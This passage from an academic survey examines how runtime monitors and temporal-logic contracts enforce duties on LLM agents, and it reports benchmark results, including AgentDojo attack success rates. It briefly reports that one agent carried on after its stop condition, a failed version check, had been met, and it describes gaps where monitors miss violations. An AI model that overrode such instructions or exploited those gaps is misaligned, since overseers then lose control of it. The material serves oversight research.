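The printed policies show how easily an obligation can be misspecified. The software policy by default denies every action that it does not explicitly permit, and it permits installing but not notifying. Unless another policy permits notifying, the agent has a duty to send a message that the system will block. Standard deontic logic rules out this conflict because whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and a program could check policies for such conflicts. In the payments policy, the 15-day limit appears only in a comment, so the policy engine cannot reason about it.

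### Duties that stay open until the run ends

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write duties as contracts in linear temporal logic over finite traces. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. In the delivery example, a contract could assume that the nurse holds the door and guarantee that the robot makes the delivery. If the nurse does not hold the door, the robot can fail to deliver without violating the contract. Horty's conditional ought has a similar effect, but we can also use it to work out what the robot should do when the door is shut, which the contract does not specify.

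How the monitor decides whether the agent has fulfilled a guarantee depends on its form:

- **No refund before approval, and none above $42.** The monitor blocks a refund of $50 before it happens.
- **G(trigger → X response).** The required response must be the agent's next action, so the monitor rejects any other.
- **G(refund → F confirmation).** The duty stays open after a refund. At the end of the session the monitor reminds the agent, and if there is still no confirmation, it records a violation.

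The last form is an achievement obligation whose deadline is the end of the session, so it is violated if the session ends before the agent fulfils it. The violation specifications for reinforcement learning use the reverse convention, under which a robot that shuts down before noon has violated nothing. A session deadline suits a customer-service chat, but an agent that runs indefinitely could put off the confirmation forever.

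Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on 280 customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. "Success" in the table is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that were blocked.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| a second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
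| contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with contracts. In recorded AgentDojo runs of 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the remaining attacks involved no harmful tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block.

Another of their tests measures how often a model completes tasks, and how often it does so without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but completed none in all four without breaking a rule. One rule, against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, accounts for almost all of the difference. Without it, the figures rise from zero to 59%, 26% and 19%. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about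 serious misconduct, and an unranked list of duties cannot distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

Some rules concern the same object at different steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. It estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. One rule is that the agent must validate certain intermediate results before using them:

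G(("x needs validation" ∧ "the agent uses x") → P"x validated")

Here P means "at some earlier step". In a recorded run, the agent validated its final output but never the motion estimate. Each call was acceptable by itself, so the violation is visible only in the whole trace. The VIGIL system gives the rule and the recorded facts to a solver, which identifies the call responsible for any contradiction between them. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call. At the end of the run, it checks duties that required a later action.

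In 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 with violations and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. A system that checks one proposed action at a time caught 34, and a language model that read the whole run caught 48. Li and colleagues then monitored 216 runs with instructions and tools that companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks had published for agents. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one, the agent's instructions were to stop if a program was out of date, but it carried on after the version check had failed.

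A language model translates the written instructions into VIGIL's rules, and this causes some of the errors. In one false alarm, it turned a rule about bulk changes to a calendar into a rule about any change. The translation can use only actions that occur in the run, and VIGIL sets aside clauses that it cannot express with them. A duty like notifying the security officer could therefore be set aside when an agent fails to perform it, because the run may contain no notification for the rule to refer to.

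Translating a duty into a condition on actions can reverse its effect. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, monitor a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. They split each rule into conditions on place, time and the meaning of texts. Checking all three stopped every attack in their tests with no false alarms, while checking only one or two let many through. One instruction is to evacuate urgent casualties within the hour. The corresponding formula says that if a flight for an urgent casualty launches, the casualty must have occurred within the past hour. An agent that never launches satisfies this formula. After 61 minutes, launching would violate it, although the casualty needs the flight more urgently than before. Expressing the original duty would require a formula that is violated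 when the hour passes without an evacuation, and a duty to fly late if the agent has missed the deadline.

### Do these systems represent ability, knowledge or groups?

The dominance ought in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic already requires that the agent be able to do what it ought to do. Xiao and colleagues check only whether at least one sequence of events would satisfy all the contracts, which shows that compliance is possible but not that the agent can ensure it. For example, a duty to obtain a manager's approval and then issue a refund passes the check, although the manager may refuse. To test for ability, the program would have to look for a strategy that works whatever the manager does, as in ATL.

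The systems for language-model agents record what an agent has received, but none has an operator for what it knows. The rules of Palumbo and colleagues trace which documents may have influenced an email, and a contract can make a duty begin when a tool returns a certain result. Such records are a workable substitute for knowledge when a duty begins with an agent learning something, as the doctors' duty to a bleeding patient does, but an agent may receive a message without understanding it. Kekatos and colleagues represent uncertainty by using four possible verdicts instead of two, but this is the monitor's uncertainty, not the agent's.

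Group duties are also missing, except in the right-of-way rule. Xiao and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment, and Joshi and colleagues attach each obligation to an individual actor. Suppose one agent installs the software and knows the details, while only another can write to the security officer. The policy can oblige either agent to report the details, but neither can do so alone.
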